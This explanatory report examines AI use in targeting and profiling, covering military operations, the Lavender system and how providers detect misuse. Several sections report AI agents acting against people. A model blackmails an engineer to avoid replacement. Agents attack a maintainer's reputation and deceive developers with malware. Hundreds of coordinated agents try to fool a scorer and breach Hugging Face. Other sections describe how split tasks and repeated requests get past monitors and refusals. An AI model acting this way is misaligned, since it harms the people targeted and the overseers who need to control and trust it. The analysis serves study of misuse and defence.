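Peter Asaro, co-founder of the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, says in Scientific American's *How Anthropic’s safety-first ethos collided with the Pentagon* that people who decide which targets on a list to bomb provide the kind of human supervision that campaigners want. But he says they can still come to rely on the AI to choose the targets, and that how carefully anyone examines each one is "a separate question".

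### Claude in Venezuela and Iran

American forces raided Venezuela on 3 January 2026 and captured its president, Nicolás Maduro. The *Wall Street Journal* later reported that the forces had used Claude in the operation through Anthropic's partnership with Palantir. According to Small Wars Journal's *Pentagon Used Anthropic's Claude in Maduro Venezuela Raid* (2026), the mission reportedly used AI-assisted targeting in the bombing of several sites in Caracas. Anthropic said it could not comment on specific operations, and the Defense Department declined to comment.

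Weeks later the United States and Israel attacked Iran. The *Journal*'s sources said that Claude had helped with intelligence assessments, target identification and battle simulations. The day before the attack, President Trump had ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products after the company refused to drop its restrictions on domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons.

These accounts have quite different kinds of support, and later summaries often make them sound more certain than they are. For example, the Soufan Center calls Claude's use through Palantir in Venezuela "confirmed", but the confirmation is the *Journal*'s report.

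| Claim | Basis |
|---|---|
| Claude was available on a classified Palantir platform from late 2024 | Public accounts |
| American forces used Claude in the Venezuela raid | The *Journal*'s report, with no official confirmation |
| Claude helped to identify targets before the strikes on Iran | The *Journal*'s unnamed sources |
| Claude ran inside Maven during the Iran operation | The Soufan Center's inference from earlier use and Palantir's contracts |
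| American forces struck a particular target because Claude proposed it | No public evidence |

"Used in the operation" could mean that Claude ranked targets or that it translated documents. Emelia Probasco, a researcher at Georgetown University, told Scientific American that the military has many "boring applications" for language models. Nobody can attribute a strike or a death to Claude without knowing which task it did.

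Even Anthropic may not know when the military uses Claude. Scientific American reports that one of the company's executives contacted Palantir after the Venezuela raid to ask whether the forces had used the model, which suggests that Anthropic couldn't monitor it on the military's classified network. Anthropic learned about Chinese and Iranian surveillance by reading users' conversations, but it seems to have had no comparable view of its own government's operations.

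### The Lavender reports of 2024

In an earlier case, a system proposed people as targets instead of warehouses. In April 2024 the Israeli outlets *+972 Magazine* and *Local Call* published interviews with six unnamed intelligence officers about the system, Lavender. They said that it scored people in Gaza on how likely they were to be militants, and that at one stage it had marked as many as 37,000. Lavender was an older kind of scoring system, not a language model.

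The officers said that a sample check had found that about 10% of the people the system marked either were not militants or had only loose connections to them. They also said that reviewers often spent about 20 seconds on each name before approving an attack, mainly to make sure the target was a man.

If the error rate held for the whole list, about 3,700 of the 37,000 people were listed by mistake. One officer spending 20 seconds on each name could have reviewed the list in 206 hours, or about five working weeks. The U.S. Army's manual allows days or weeks to find a single target hiding among civilians. A reviewer who checks only whether the person is a man can catch almost none of the errors, since most people wrongly marked would presumably also be men.

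The Israeli military denied the account. It said it didn't use AI to identify militants or predict whether someone was one, that the system was a database for cross-referencing intelligence, and that analysts had to examine each target independently. Part of the dispute may be over wording, because a database that ranks people by suspicion could fit both descriptions. The disagreement about the reviews is factual, and only records of how long reviewers took and what they looked at could settle it. The military hasn't published those records. The reports don't show how many people died because of a wrong score, since other officers and other intelligence may also have influenced each attack.

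### What lone attackers lack

A lone attacker who asks the same model the same question as an American intelligence officer will get a much less useful answer. The officer's system can draw on satellite images and classified reports, and he has colleagues who can spot mistakes. If he approves a target, aircraft can reach it within hours. The attacker has only public information and what he can tell the model himself. He must then get a weapon, reach the place and carry out the attack without losing his nerve or attracting attention. Reports from Venezuela and Iran therefore provide almost no evidence of what he could do with Claude.

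Boko Haram falls somewhere between the two. It has no satellites, but it has fighters, workshops, captured weapons and enough people to have up to 23 of them question chatbots. If bad advice kills some of its members, the group can ask again and keep trying. A man building a bomb in his garage may get the same advice, but his first serious mistake is likely to kill him or bring the police.

An army already employs experts in explosives, maps and tactics, so a chatbot may add little. A lone attacker has nobody he can safely ask, so the same modest answer could help him more, although he can do less with it. The benefit is probably greatest for people who already have the materials and the determination but keep getting stuck on practical problems, since driving a car into a crowd takes no technical help and a biological weapon takes much more than advice.

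Most of what keeps violent attackers from succeeding would not stop Marta Lind's contractor. He may not want to hurt her, and he needs neither weapons nor courage to send someone to photograph her in a café.

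## Agents that investigated or targeted people without being asked

In nearly every operation described so far, a person chose the target, or at least the kind of person to target, before an AI system did any work. At the highest degree of autonomy, the AI chooses the person or organisation itself, as the mining company's agent does when it targets Marta Lind after being told only to improve press coverage. Anthropic got models to do something similar in simulations in 2025. In 2026, agents chose real people and a real company as targets, although two of the three incidents below began as tests of hacking skill.

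### Blackmail in a simulated company

Anthropic gave Claude Opus 4 access to a fictional company's emails. Some implied that the company would soon replace the model with another AI system, and others implied that the engineer responsible for the replacement was having an affair. Opus 4 often threatened to reveal the affair if the replacement went ahead, according to a passage from Anthropic's test results quoted on programmer Simon Willison's blog.

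In June 2025 Anthropic published a larger study of 16 models, including some from other companies, and called the behaviour "agentic misalignment". The researchers gave each model control of an email account in a simulated company. TechTalks' *Anthropic research shows the insider threat of agentic misalignment* (2025) reports that, under enough pressure, leading models took harmful actions to achieve their goals or to keep themselves running. A blog summary, *Do AI Models Act Like Insider Threats?* (2025), gives Opus 4's blackmail rate as 96% when the model had a human-like name such as "Alex" and 84% when it had none. Playing a named character may therefore explain some of the blackmail, but not most of it.

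The usual objection is that the scenario was contrived. The emails contained a threat to the model and a secret about the one person who could carry it out, which made blackmail an obvious next step. The model also did little investigating, because the researchers had put the secret where the model would find it, and it had little choice of target, because only one person was worth threatening.

The objection is correct that the 96% is the rate of blackmail once an agent is in this situation, not the rate at which agents get into it. But real mailboxes contain secrets about people who make decisions. If one mailbox in 100,000 held a similar coincidence, a million agents each reading one mailbox would find ten. Both rates also come from a 2025 model, so they are a poor guide to what current models would do.

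### The attack on Scott Shambaugh

In February 2026, an agent called MJ Rathbun offered a small speed improvement to matplotlib, a Python charting library. Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer, rejected it because matplotlib requires a human to be involved in new contributions. The agent replied with a link to a blog post it had written accusing him of prejudice (Willison, 2026).

According to *When Bots Byte Back*, the agent looked through Shambaugh's coding history and personal information, then accused him of discrimination and insecurity and speculated about his psychological motives. Shambaugh says in his blog series, *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, that the 1,100-word attack contained obvious factual errors. About a quarter of the comments he saw still took the agent's side, generally where someone had linked directly to its post.

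The agent ran on OpenClaw, software that lets people set up agents with their own accounts. Its operator later came forward anonymously and called the project a social experiment in contributing to scientific software. The operator denied ordering the attack or reading it before publication, and said they had given the agent very short instructions, such as "respond how you want". When the agent reported the angry reactions, the operator told it to act more professionally, but left it running for six days after the attack and did not explain why.

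An OpenClaw agent has a personality file that both the operator and the agent can edit. Rathbun's file described it as a "scientific programming God" and included an instruction not to back down if it was right, but also one not to be an asshole. The operator couldn't say when the line about not backing down had appeared, so the agent may have written part of the personality it acted out.

Shambaugh estimates a 75% chance that the agent acted without direction, a 20% chance that the operator ordered or approved the attack, and a 5% chance that a human wrote it while pretending to be an AI. His best evidence is the agent's activity on GitHub, the website where matplotlib's developers share code. Shambaugh found that the agent had worked at regular intervals, day and night, for 59 hours and published the attack eight hours into that stretch. This is good evidence that software did the work,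 since no human could easily have kept it up. It is weak evidence about who had the idea, because a one-line message from the operator would have left no trace on GitHub.

The operator's statement doesn't settle the question either, because nobody can verify it and the anonymous operator has good reason to play down their part in the scandal. But the agent published an apology within the same 59 hours and attacked nobody else, which would be odd if the operator had set it up to cause trouble.

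Shambaugh argues that whether the operator ordered the attack matters less than people think, since either way somebody can now damage a stranger's reputation cheaply and without being traced. That is true for the victim, but the question matters a great deal for judging autonomy. If the operator ordered it, a human chose the target and the agent only carried out the attack. If the operator's account is true, this is a real case of the highest degree of autonomy, because the operator left every reply to the agent and so also left it to decide whom to attack.

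### Nineteen actions on the live internet

The UK AI Security Institute's *Incident Report* (2026) describes 122 runs that the institute itself carried out in July 2026, in which AI agents tried to solve a hacking exercise on a simulated network. The institute had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' filters against hacking. In ten of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unrequested actions against real people and organisations.

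| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Unsanctioned actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

Mythos 5 did this in about 21% of its runs, but the runs weren't independent. One agent left public messages offering to collaborate, with instructions for reusing its accounts, and later agents found and used what it had left. A single agent also took most of the 19 actions in one sustained effort.

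That agent's run lasted 34.5 hours. Socket's *UK Cyber Test* reports that the agent searched the internet for terms from the fictional exercise, and that coincidental matches led it to two developers and a software project unconnected to the test. The agent began by misidentifying its target, much as agents gave wrong names for pseudonymous accounts, and in this case nobody checked the match before the agent acted on it.

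The agent then researched the project's two maintainers and proposed a code change containing malware. It emailed both under invented identities. When another user warned publicly that the change was malicious, the agent denied it and edited its earlier activity to look harmless. It also posted a supportive review from a second account. Willison reproduces a summary of the agent's reasoning, in which it planned to wait a few minutes before posting so that the review would seem independent.

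This was operational planning, because the agent kept changing its approach as people responded. The attempt failed because a maintainer refused the code. AISI found no resulting harm, though it says that several cases came close to causing harm and that avoiding it depended on people being careful.

Willison thinks the attacks were "entirely unsurprising", given the internet access and the missing filters. Those choices explain why nothing stopped the agents, but not why they tried to deceive anyone. AISI had neither told them to deceive people nor told them not to. Some agents had faulty instructions that made the exercise look impossible without going beyond its scope. But the same behaviour appeared in some runs where the agent had everything it needed to solve the exercise properly.

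AISI can't yet say when the agent understood that it was acting in the real world, or how far it believed it was in a fictional test, and describes its findings so far as mixed. If the agent thought the developers were characters in the test, its deception was closer to a move in a game, although the people receiving the emails couldn't have known that.

### Seven hundred agents against one company

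In the same month, agents that OpenAI was testing attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Their target was an organisation, so the incident reveals little about profiling individuals, but it is the best evidence so far of how large numbers of agents plan together.

OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a set of tasks in which an agent must use a specified flaw to break into software and retrieve a "flag", data that proves it got in. The agents were supposed to work separately. About 1,200 found a way to leave each other messages, and roughly 700 of those joined the attack, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, a research organisation that tests AI models. OpenAI let two METR staff and a researcher from Redwood Research, another research group, examine the records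 over six days.

The benchmark's creators estimate that 30 to 40% of its target programs can't be broken into through the specified flaw. Many of the agents that started exchanging messages had unknowingly received one of these impossible tasks. Within hours they had worked out how to generate the flags without breaking in. They expected the automated scorer to read their records and reject flags obtained that way, so they began looking for a way to fool it.

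One agent became a coordinator and sent out hundreds of assignments. Agents that accepted them often passed parts on to others, and in a random sample of 30 agents, nine had received work that traced back to the coordinator. Separate groups tried to swap the target programs for easier ones, alter the records of their own actions, and find out how the scorer worked. Some agents looked for others that had nearly used up their task budgets and persuaded them to run experiments that might ruin those tasks. The agents developed words for claiming a job or vetoing a plan, but they still duplicated work and sometimes came into conflict.

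The agents targeted Hugging Face because they expected its private data to contain records of other ExploitGym runs. On 10 July, one agent posted working Hugging Face login credentials that it had found exposed on the internet. On 11 July, after agents had found and reproduced a weakness in the company's systems, hundreds of them dropped their other projects to join in. More than 90% of the 533 agents active in the exchange at that stage took part. Together, the agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production machines and downloaded four private code repositories, according to OpenAI's technical report.

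The accounts differ on what the agents were looking for. An early report in Fortune (2026) said it was answers to the test, and OpenAI's technical report says the agents inferred that Hugging Face might host relevant models, datasets and solutions. METR concludes that they were mainly trying to understand the scorer. METR's explanation fits the agents' behaviour better, because answers would have been useless to an agent already confident that its task was impossible.

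METR understands that OpenAI had never switched on the scorer check that worried the agents, so they could have submitted their generated flags on the first day and passed. Instead, they planned a complicated attack quite competently while falsely believing the check was on, and none of them managed to correct that belief. They never found a general way to fool the scorer during the period METR examined.

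METR's account of the planning relies on analysis by AI agents, because there was far too much material for the three investigators to read. Those agents used GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that took part in the attack, and METR warns that their analysis could exaggerate how impressive and well coordinated the attackers were. The count of participants is probably more reliable than the descriptions of what they were doing, because the investigators could trace messages to the individual agents that sent them.

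### A means or an aim

An agent may harm someone because that helps it achieve a goal it was given, or because it has formed the aim of hurting that person. The two cases can look identical from outside, but they should differ once the harm stops being useful to the goal. Only an agent that aims to hurt the person would then continue, even if that hindered its task.

The mildest example comes from Anthropic's test of whether models could locate Twitter users, in which the models regularly tried to identify the users unasked. Two models tried to identify one user as a possible way to find her address. She had written a memorial post that gave her grandmother's surname, and each model ran a surname or genealogy search on it. They found the right metropolitan area for the family but placed the user 87 to 95 km from her home.

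The incidents in July follow the same pattern on a much larger scale. AISI describes an agent working to get its code approved, and says deception emerged as a by-product of pursuing the task. At Hugging Face, activity fell off on 12 July, after many of the agents' runs had ended and the break-in had revealed nothing useful about the scorer. Both happened at about the same time, so the decline is only weak evidence that the remaining agents stopped because the attack was no longer useful. A Hugging Face employee who worked on the company's investigation told Fortune that the agent "wasn't trying to break things".

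METR found that the agents recognised the attack as unethical and outside their assigned tasks, and joined it anyway. Their goals had also shifted, though they had not become hostile to Hugging Face. An agent that ruins its own task to help several hundred others is no longer simply doing what its user asked, and METR attributes this partly to a general inclination to help other agents.

The Shambaugh case is harder to classify, because the agent's post went well beyond arguing for the code and attacked his character. But the post also pressured him to accept the change, and the agent afterwards resumed offering code to other projects. A language model trained on many angry posts by rejected contributors can produce another without any lasting wish to harm the person it is about.

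The blackmail experiments come closest to showing a model with an aim of its own, since nobody had told Opus 4 to prevent its replacement. Even there, Opus 4 threatened the engineer in order to stay in operation. The evidence that agents use harmful means is therefore much stronger than the evidence that they form hostile aims. However, investigators infer motives largely from what the models write while working. METR also found that its AI analysts tended to adopt the point of view of the agents they were reading about, which could make those agents' motives look better than they were.

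The engineer, Shambaugh and the maintainer in AISI's test all had the power to refuse something the agent was trying to get. If agents select people for this reason, those most at risk are people whose jobs include refusing requests.

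## What AI providers can detect and what they miss

The company that runs the model is often the first outsider with a chance to notice targeting, whether a contractor or an agent chooses the target. Social media sites usually discover an influence operation once its posts are circulating, but Anthropic points out that a model provider may see people choosing targets and writing the material beforehand. The same should apply to profiling. Marta Lind doesn't know anyone is compiling a file on her, but a contractor who wants a model's help has to give the model some information about her.

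### From a single request to a ban

Suppose the contractor asks Claude for Lind's home address and daily routine. The model may refuse because its developers trained it to. A separate program, called a classifier, may also block the exchange, regardless of how the model would have answered. Checking every exchange thoroughly would take too much computation, so Anthropic uses two stages, as *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) explains. The first tests the model's internal numbers in every exchange, which takes very little computation. A classifier that needs more computation then examines only the exchanges that look suspicious.

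Harmless requests can trigger such checks too. In *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Models Own Behaviour* (2026), one monitor flagged a user who wanted synonyms for "happy" that they could "murder" in the opening paragraph of an essay.

One blocked request reveals little about a user, so the provider also looks at the whole account. Guru and colleagues, for example, developed a risk score for this. Classifiers and human investigators supply some of the points, and Claude grades the user's technical skill from their prompts and use of tools.

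The provider then looks for links to other accounts. Anthropic found that two of the three Chinese "stability maintenance" operations connected through the same commercial VPN server. In another case, more than 3,500 accounts were extracting Claude's reasoning to train a rival company's models. Anthropic could link them because they all sent the same fixed prompt, according to *The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction* (2026).

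Human investigators have to work out who is behind the accounts and what those people want. They compare the conversations with public records, and sometimes they start from an outside tip. The research project All Eyes on Wagner alerted Anthropic to a Russian propaganda operation in the Central African Republic. A warning from OpenAI about users who had returned to OpenAI's platform led Anthropic to an operation in Kenya. Anthropic's own systems had apparently not flagged either operation.

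After banning the accounts, the provider can adjust its detectors to look for the same behaviour. It can also share indicators, such as web addresses and account names, with other companies. Instead of banning an account, Anthropic can demand proof of identity if the account shows signs of resale or of use from an unsupported country.

### Why profiling looks like ordinary research

A bank employee checking a new client, a journalist investigating a public contract and a man stalking his former wife can all send a model the same request, worded identically, for where a woman has worked, who her business partners are and whether she has ever been to court. Even if the model prompts them for a reason, it can't verify the answer.

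Classifiers work better when the subject itself is a warning sign. Anthropic describes a researcher who wanted help with experiments on adapting bird flu to mammals. The company's classifiers blocked this work on its stronger models, so the researcher could use only the weakest ones, which provided mainly clerical help. Profiling has no comparable set of dangerous subjects, because any person can be a target and most questions about people are harmless.

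In some of Anthropic's other cases, the individual parts of a harmful project looked ordinary. A buyer in Russia used Claude to obtain goods with military uses through intermediaries, but each request was for something like a price quote, a tender document or a list of suppliers. A Chinese app studio used Claude to play more than 4,700 invented people on dating apps, and these personas talked to at least 25,000 real users in two weeks. The studio's instructions to the model looked like those of a normal companion app, and the deception wasn't visible in any single exchange.

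Requests for software are also hard to judge, because a program that matches phone numbers to names looks much the same whether a call centre or a security service wants it. Claude refused explicit profiling requests from the two Iranian security units, but Anthropic admits that its safeguards let through many of their requests for surveillance tools.

Signs of harm may also appear only across several sessions. On Monday the contractor asks for a summary of Lind's articles. On Wednesday he asks which cafés near her office are busy in the morning, and on Friday he asks the model to tidy up a timetable. A monitor that examines each conversation separately would probably pass all three. He may not be splitting the work to hide it, since people routinely spread a project over a week, so a provider can't treat task splitting as evidence of bad intent.

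### Where Claude's safeguards failed

Anthropic reports that GTG-30006, an Iranian actor, used Claude to develop malware and phishing pages aimed at people inside Iran. Claude refused nine out of ten openly malicious direct requests, but Anthropic acknowledges that its safeguards "performed less consistently" when the actor divided the work across smaller sessions. Anthropic gives no refusal rate for the divided work, so the size of the drop is unknown. The rate for direct requests is also imprecise if it comes from exactly ten requests, because nine refusals would be compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 55% to nearly 100%.

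Isak and Dressman (2026), in *Magnet*, measured the effect of splitting a harmful task under controlled conditions. They gave nine models two tasks, building a phishing kit and making a Molotov cocktail, and ran each combination of model, task and delivery method 20 times. A run succeeded if another language model judged that the tested model had supplied at least half the items on a checklist. The average success rate was 18.7% when the whole task came in one prompt, 26% over several turns of one conversation, and 37.4% across separate sessions. However, splitting made little difference with GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

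In GTG-14021, the "stability maintenance" case, Claude refused to process a weekly report, then complied when the user asked again and produced the guidance that named ten citizens for "control". In another of the three linked operations, it complied over many sessions and no safeguard intervened. Anthropic says it is using these failures to develop new safeguards and train its models.

A refusal can still help a provider detect misuse if the provider records it. An account that asks for help suppressing petitioners, is refused and then asks for something similar deserves a closer look. A system that judges each request separately won't take the earlier refusal into account.

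Refusals also tended to stop only the worst part of an operation. In the Syrian recruitment case, Claude declined requests for covert interrogation and for large-scale fake personas, but still helped with much of the recruitment. In the dating case, Claude sometimes recognised the harm in its reasoning, including when a user had disclosed a serious illness or acute distress, but stayed in character.

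### Ten thousand false alarms

If a provider responded to these failures by making its detectors more sensitive, most of the alarms would be false because hostile users are so rare. Suppose a provider has 10 million accounts, and 100 of them belong to people profiling targets to harm them. A detector that catches 95% of the hostile accounts and wrongly flags only 0.1% of the others would flag 95 hostile accounts and about 10,000 others.

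True alarms: 0.95 × 100 = 95

False alarms: 0.001 × 9,999,900 ≈ 10,000

Fewer than one in a hundred flagged accounts is hostile. At 20 minutes per account, one reviewer would need about 3,400 hours, or 84 working weeks, to check them all, and most of the hostile users would have finished by then.

The provider therefore needs a second stage of review before it bans anyone. In the table, this stage is assumed to correctly identify 90% of the hostile accounts that reach it, or about 86.

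| Share of false alarms the second stage clears | Innocent accounts still flagged | Share of flagged accounts that are hostile |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1,000 | 8% |
| 99% | 100 | 46% |
| 99.9% | 10 | 90% |

If the second stage cleared 99% of the false alarms, the provider would still ban more innocent accounts than hostile ones. For nine in ten bans to be correct, the second stage would have to clear 99.9% of the false alarms while keeping nearly all the real cases. The two stages together would then wrongly ban about one innocent account in a million.

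The second stage can't do this by rereading the same conversation. A journalist whom the classifier flagged as a possible stalker will probably look like one to a reviewer too. The reviewer needs different information, such as the account's history, its links to banned accounts or evidence of who the user is. Even then, it may be better to use weak evidence to prioritize accounts for review than to ban them. *Cross-Agent Campaign Attribution* (2026) recommends this for software that links sessions by features such as writing style. The software ranks cases that other monitors have already raised and doesn't block anyone.

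### Monitoring across conversations and accounts

Published error rates are much worse than the 0.1% in this example. In *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks*, Brown, Bhargav and colleagues (2026) built a monitor for harmful projects spread across many accounts. They first showed that a standard monitor, which examines one conversation at a time, caught hacking tasks divided between accounts only about a fifth as often as earlier kinds of agent attack.

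Their own monitor first gives each request a suspicion score, then converts the conversation into an embedding and groups it with similar conversations from other users. When a request is suspicious enough, or its group has accumulated enough suspicious material, a language model reads the related conversations together and decides whether they belong to one project. Most requests never reach this last step, so about 99% of traffic passes with almost no delay.

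The team hid the hacking tasks among harmless conversations from coding and web-browsing agents and compared the two monitors.

| Harmless conversations per harmful one | Monitor | Campaigns caught | Harmless conversations refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Across accounts | 81–87% | 2.4–3.1% |
| 10 | One conversation at a time | 75% | 2.7% |
| 100 | Across accounts | 65.8% | 1.47% |
| 100 | One conversation at a time | 55% | 1.47% |

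Monitoring across accounts clearly helps, but it caught fewer campaigns when harmless traffic was heavier, and real traffic would be heavier still. The hypothetical provider has about 100,000 innocent accounts for each hostile one. If each innocent account held a single conversation, a false-alarm rate of 1.47% would mean refusing about 147,000 innocent conversations. A campaign also counted as caught if the monitor refused even one of its harmful requests, possibly after most of the work was done.

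The experiment tested only hacking, where subtasks share features, such as the software they attack, that help the monitor group them. Requests about Lind's articles, a café and a timetable might have nothing in common except the contractor. Brown and colleagues acknowledge that someone who works hard to disguise the subtasks can still avoid detection. *Benchmarking Misuse Mitigation Against Covert Adversaries* (2025), an earlier study, also found that split tasks could often get past a monitor that read across conversations.

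Timing is a further weakness. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) tested 17 monitor set-ups on about 6,200 transcripts. The best approach did well by the usual measure. Given one harmful split task and one harmless transcript, it would rate the harmful one as more suspicious about 95% of the time. But on split tasks, all the monitors did poorly at raising their first alarm between the agent's first harmful step and the completion of the task. If the alarm comes after the contractor has Lind's address, the provider can ban him, but he will still have the address.

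Pramod and colleagues also measure how many harmful transcripts a monitor catches when it is allowed to flag up to 10% of harmless ones. They note that misuse is rare in the real world but not in a benchmark. For the provider with 10 million accounts, a 10% rate would mean a million false alarms.

Isak and Dressman propose tracking what users have obtained instead of what they seem to intend. Experts list the components of a harmful project, such as a fake login page and code for sending emails. Their detector, Magnet, records each component a user acquires in any session and flags the user once they have enough of them. Harmless sessions add nothing to this record, so they can't dilute the evidence. The design assumes that the user keeps to one account and doesn't adapt to the detector.

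A checklist that ignores intent would probably work less well for profiling than for phishing kits. A checklist for profiling might include a person's real name, employer, close contacts, home address and weekly routine. The contractor would match most of these items, but so would a biographer or a private investigator serving court papers. Ignoring intent makes the detector harder to deceive, but with profiling, intent is often the only difference between a harmful user and a legitimate one.

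### Activity that providers cannot see

All these methods require the provider to have access to users' conversations, so they can't detect misuse of open-weight or other models that people run on their own computers, such as those that write dossiers for Mali's surveillance platform. A Chinese military researcher who built software for suppressing air defences used Claude alongside a model on an internal network, and Anthropic could see only Claude's part of the work.

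Resellers also hide people, by buying or stealing access to a model and selling it on, so one account may carry the requests of many strangers. Anthropic found one account that served more than a dozen unrelated customers and exchanged tens of thousands of messages within days. The history of such an account can't be treated as one person's, and banning the account cuts off every customer, including any who did nothing harmful.

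A reseller can also spread its traffic thinly across many accounts. Anthropic says that the Chinese company Moonshot forwarded almost 300,000 of its own customers' requests to Claude in ten days through 5,380 accounts. That is about six requests per account per day, which looks like ordinary use. *The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction* proves that if relayed requests follow the same statistical pattern as ordinary users' requests, no monitor that sees only the requests can tell them apart. In practice the patterns may differ, since a reseller that mixes several people's sessions in one account could produce odd changes of subject. Providers can also use evidence other than the requests, such as metadata, which Anthropic says is part of how it looks for resale networks.

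Stolen access creates a similar problem, because the activity appears to come from the legitimate owner. The French-speaking hacker who published a search engine for leaked data used only other people's access keys for a month.

Some services promise to retain no data. A classifier can still block a request as it arrives, but investigators have no record to review later and can't connect requests made on different days. In May 2026 a classifier blocked a grant application for research that could make the chikungunya virus more dangerous. Anthropic's investigation led to a platform that served dozens of life scientists in countries where the company doesn't offer Claude. The platform had used a zero-retention service to keep its content hidden.

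Anthropic banned the accounts and worked with partners to take down the networks behind the platform. The operator regained access within days and was working from new accounts under new identities within weeks, while the scientists continued to reach Claude through zero-retention partners. Separately, Anthropic banned a group of nearly 5,000 accounts that it attributed to Alibaba, and the traffic quickly moved to a second group. The number of banned accounts is therefore a poor guide to how many people a provider has stopped. A determined operator can often return after a ban, but the ban still delays them, costs them money, and gives the provider another pattern to look for.

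### What MITRE's catalogue leaves out

Investigators also lack a common way to describe what makes some AI-assisted attacks dangerous. Security teams compare attacks using MITRE ATT&CK, a catalogue that gives each hacking technique an identification number. Guru and colleagues could match all their observations to entries in the catalogue, but it had no entry for a model that links the stages of an attack, adapts to what it finds, or carries out steps without human involvement.

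This is probably because the catalogue describes what attackers do, such as stealing a password or copying a database. Orchestration concerns how those actions fit together and who decides on the next one. The victim's records may look the same whether a person or a model decided to steal the password.

The spying group GTG-1002 therefore looks much like dozens of the study's medium-risk users in the catalogue. A security team that ranked attackers by how many techniques they used would have missed how much Claude did on its own, and couldn't have used the catalogue's numbers to describe it to another team.

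Anthropic is developing its own signals for such behaviour, including long sequences of autonomous steps and changes of direction that the model chooses. In June 2026 it was discussing with MITRE how the catalogue could cover them. New entries would probably help providers most, because providers can read the model's decisions, while a targeted organisation usually sees only the effects. The catalogue covers attacks on computers, so an operation that ends with someone photographing Lind in a café would remain largely outside it.

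### The privacy cost of monitoring

A provider has to collect and connect information about its own users to catch those who profile other people. Lind might be among the first people this harms. She uses a model to research the mining company's directors, their addresses and their business partners, so her account may look much like the contractor's. If it is one of the 10,000 false alarms, a reviewer may open her conversations and see the name of her source, which the contractor is trying to find.

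Anthropic's report contains evidence for this objection. The company searched 30 days of activity linked to what it calls adversarial state institutions and found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. It also writes that researchers "inadvertently disclose secrets" that are valuable for defence. Some of the people whose conversations it examined thought they were using Moonshot's or DeepSeek's models, but those companies had forwarded their requests to Claude. Anthropic didn't cause that exposure, but it studied the conversations and published descriptions of some.

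Anthropic replies that it can't provide safe access without some monitoring. It argues that the same biological research can serve medicine or weapons, so a classifier given only the request can't block all the harm without also blocking useful work. It therefore wants evidence about users and their institutions, and enough retained data to identify misuse. This argument is persuasive for a small number of laboratories working on dangerous viruses, but much weaker as a reason to keep everybody's conversations. Anthropic applies it specifically to advanced biology.

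The company withheld the names of the scientists' institutions and countries because it doesn't claim that the scientists meant harm, and because disclosing those names could put the scientists at risk. Guru and colleagues likewise anonymised the accounts in their study. These precautions protect users from the public, but not from the provider or anyone who gains access to its records.

Analysing conversations in aggregate protects privacy better. Anthropic's Clio system groups past conversations by similarity so staff can study patterns of use, though Brown and colleagues consider such grouping too slow and expensive for live monitoring. Summaries of a group can still leak private details, and *CanaryBench* (2026) is a stress test for such leaks. *Urania* (2025) uses differential privacy, a mathematical guarantee that the published summaries would be almost the same if any single conversation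 were changed. The guarantee doesn't yet cover everything one person has written.

Differential privacy also limits what a provider can detect, because it prevents any single conversation, including the contractor's, from noticeably changing the summary. Such a system could show that more people are asking for strangers' home addresses, but not who they are. It can help a provider decide where to strengthen safeguards, but the provider would still need another method to find an individual.

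Identity checks are another option, and may let a provider read less of what its users write. But they remove anonymity, which matters most to people with reason to fear their government. Providers could also store less, since Magnet needs only a list of the components each user has obtained, not the conversations. But the list would be a permanent record of how suspicious someone looks, and an innocent user would have no way to correct it.

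*Cross-Agent Campaign Attribution* warns that even fingerprints of writing style can reveal personal habits, and recommends limiting who can see the fingerprints and how long they are kept. The same limits would make sense for stored conversations, but keeping conversations for less time also leaves the provider with less evidence. If the provider deletes them after two days, a reviewer is less likely to find the name of Lind's source, but by Friday the provider will also have lost the contractor's request from Monday.

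## What targets, online platforms and authorities can detect

Marta Lind can detect almost nothing while the contractor reads her articles and old posts. LinkedIn can show members who has viewed their profile, but people can't see who has read most public web pages about them. Only an AI provider whose model he uses could detect him before he does something more conspicuous than reading.

| What the contractor does | Who can first notice | What they might see |
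|---|---|---|
| Reads a few public pages | The website, in principle | Visits like anyone else's |
| Copies thousands of profiles or messages | The online platform | Too many requests, or a batch of new accounts |
| Writes to Lind or her colleagues | Whoever gets the message | A stranger who knows too much |
| Scans or enters the newspaper's network | The newspaper's security staff | Bursts of requests, odd logins |
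| Sends a photographer to the café | Lind | Someone watching her |

The police usually learn of any of this only when somebody else reports it.

### How platforms recognise automated collection

Scraping means copying web pages with software. For each request, a platform can record the account, the internet address, the time and some technical details of the browser. A crude scraper stands out because it opens hundreds of profiles an hour, at regular intervals, from a data centre's address. False accounts stand out if their operator created them in a batch or runs them all from one device. X suspended 21 of the 48 accounts that Alizadeh and colleagues set up for their profiling experiment, so a platform can miss more than half of such accounts.

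Most of these signs depend on a high volume of activity, which profiling doesn't require. The Iranian unit claimed to have profiled 6,388 people in a year, or about 18 a day. One account could open that many profiles within an hour, and the contractor only has to look at Lind and the people around her.

An agent that works through an ordinary browser also removes other signs, because it loads pages in full, as a person's browser does, and can use the contractor's own long-established account and home connection. The platform then has to rely mostly on behaviour, such as the pauses between clicks. *Say Shibboleth* (Pasquini, Reworr and colleagues, 2026) describes three studies of what agents still reveal. In one, Lugoloobi and colleagues used the actions and timings recorded by a website to identify which of 14 models was driving a browser. The other two groups distinguished agent frameworks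 by the technical details of their browsers and connections.

The agents in these studies were doing harmless tasks, so they had no reason to disguise themselves. Picking out one agent among millions of human visitors is also harder than telling one model from another, because even a low error rate would lock out many people. And people use agents for ordinary tasks such as comparing flights and looking for jobs, so a platform that recognises an agent still doesn't know its purpose.

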